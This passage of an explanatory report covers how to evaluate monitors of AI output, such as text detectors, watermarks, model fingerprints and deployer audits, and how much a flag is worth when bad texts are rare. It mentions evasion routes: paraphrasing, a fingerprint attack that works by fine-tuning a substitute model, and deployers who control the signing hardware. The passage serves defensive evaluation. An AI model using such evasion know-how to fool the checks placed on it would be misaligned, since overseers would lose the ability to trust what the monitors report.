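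Ristea and Mavroudis discuss secure hardware as an alternative, in which the processor signs a statement of which model and software produced an answer. This also requires the deployer to participate, and it offers no protection if the deployer controls the whole signing system.

### How to evaluate a monitor

Developers often test a monitor against an opponent who doesn't know about it, on a narrow set of honest examples. A more demanding evaluation has five steps:

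1. State what the adversary knows and controls. It may know the general method but not the key, or see every score. A deployer also sees all the queries and chooses the model that answers them.
2. Fix the false positive rate on realistic honest variation. For a text detector, this means many kinds of writers. For an audit, it means different hardware, settings and system prompts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 independent honest trials without a false alarm.
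3. Let the adversary adapt within those limits. Earlier attacks on model fingerprints assumed that the deployer wouldn't fine-tune the cheaper model, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and their GhostPrint attack succeeded by doing exactly that. The evaluator should give the adversary a stated budget for queries and training, and keep the threshold fixed while it adapts.
4. Hold out probes until the adversary has finished. Some should be new kinds of task, because rewording a familiar question tests much less. A monitor for text needs new topics and writers for the same reason.
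5. Count an evasion only if the result is still useful. A paraphrase has to keep its meaning and quality, preferably as judged by people. A deployer has to save money after paying for imitation, extra drafts and any requests it sends to the real model.

The third step usually makes a monitor look weaker, and the fifth makes it look stronger. Reporting both raw and useful evasions shows readers how much each contributes.

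### What a flag is worth

Even a monitor that does well in such an evaluation can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 texts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are bad. With 60% power, the monitor flags 600 of the bad texts. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 5.7% of the flagged texts are bad.

The table shows how this share changes under other conditions. The second check has the same power and false positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent.

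| Situation | Bad texts flagged | Innocent texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| Two independent checks, both positive | 360 | 100 | 78% |
| One check, false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 | 600 | 30 | 95% |
| One check, half of all texts are bad | 300,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Bahri and Wieting's test sets had equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, as in the last row. High accuracy on such a set is weak evidence of how well a monitor would work on a platform where bad texts are rare.

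The result in the first row is useful for choosing which texts to check further. Reviewers would examine 10,590 texts instead of a million, and those include 60% of the bad ones. But treating each flag as a verdict would mean falsely accusing 9,990 people. A pass doesn't prove innocence either, because 400 bad texts go unflagged.

The further check needs different evidence, because rerunning the same detector on the same text would repeat its mistakes, and another detector trained on similar writing might share them. A school could ask for drafts or talk to the student about the essay.

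The third row shows why a watermark with a secret key can support a stronger conclusion, but only about where the wording came from. TechRepublic's *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content* points out that a person's own writing can come back marked after Claude edits or translates it. If a school allows students to use Claude for corrections, even a correct detection wouldn't show that a student broke the rules.

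An auditor who flags a deployer can collect answers to new prompts and ask for the seeds and settings behind answers that customers have already received. If the auditor recomputes the answers and finds large mismatches, they can show which answers the promised configuration didn't produce. A deployer that refuses to provide the seeds and settings may lose customers, but its refusal doesn't prove that it substituted another model.
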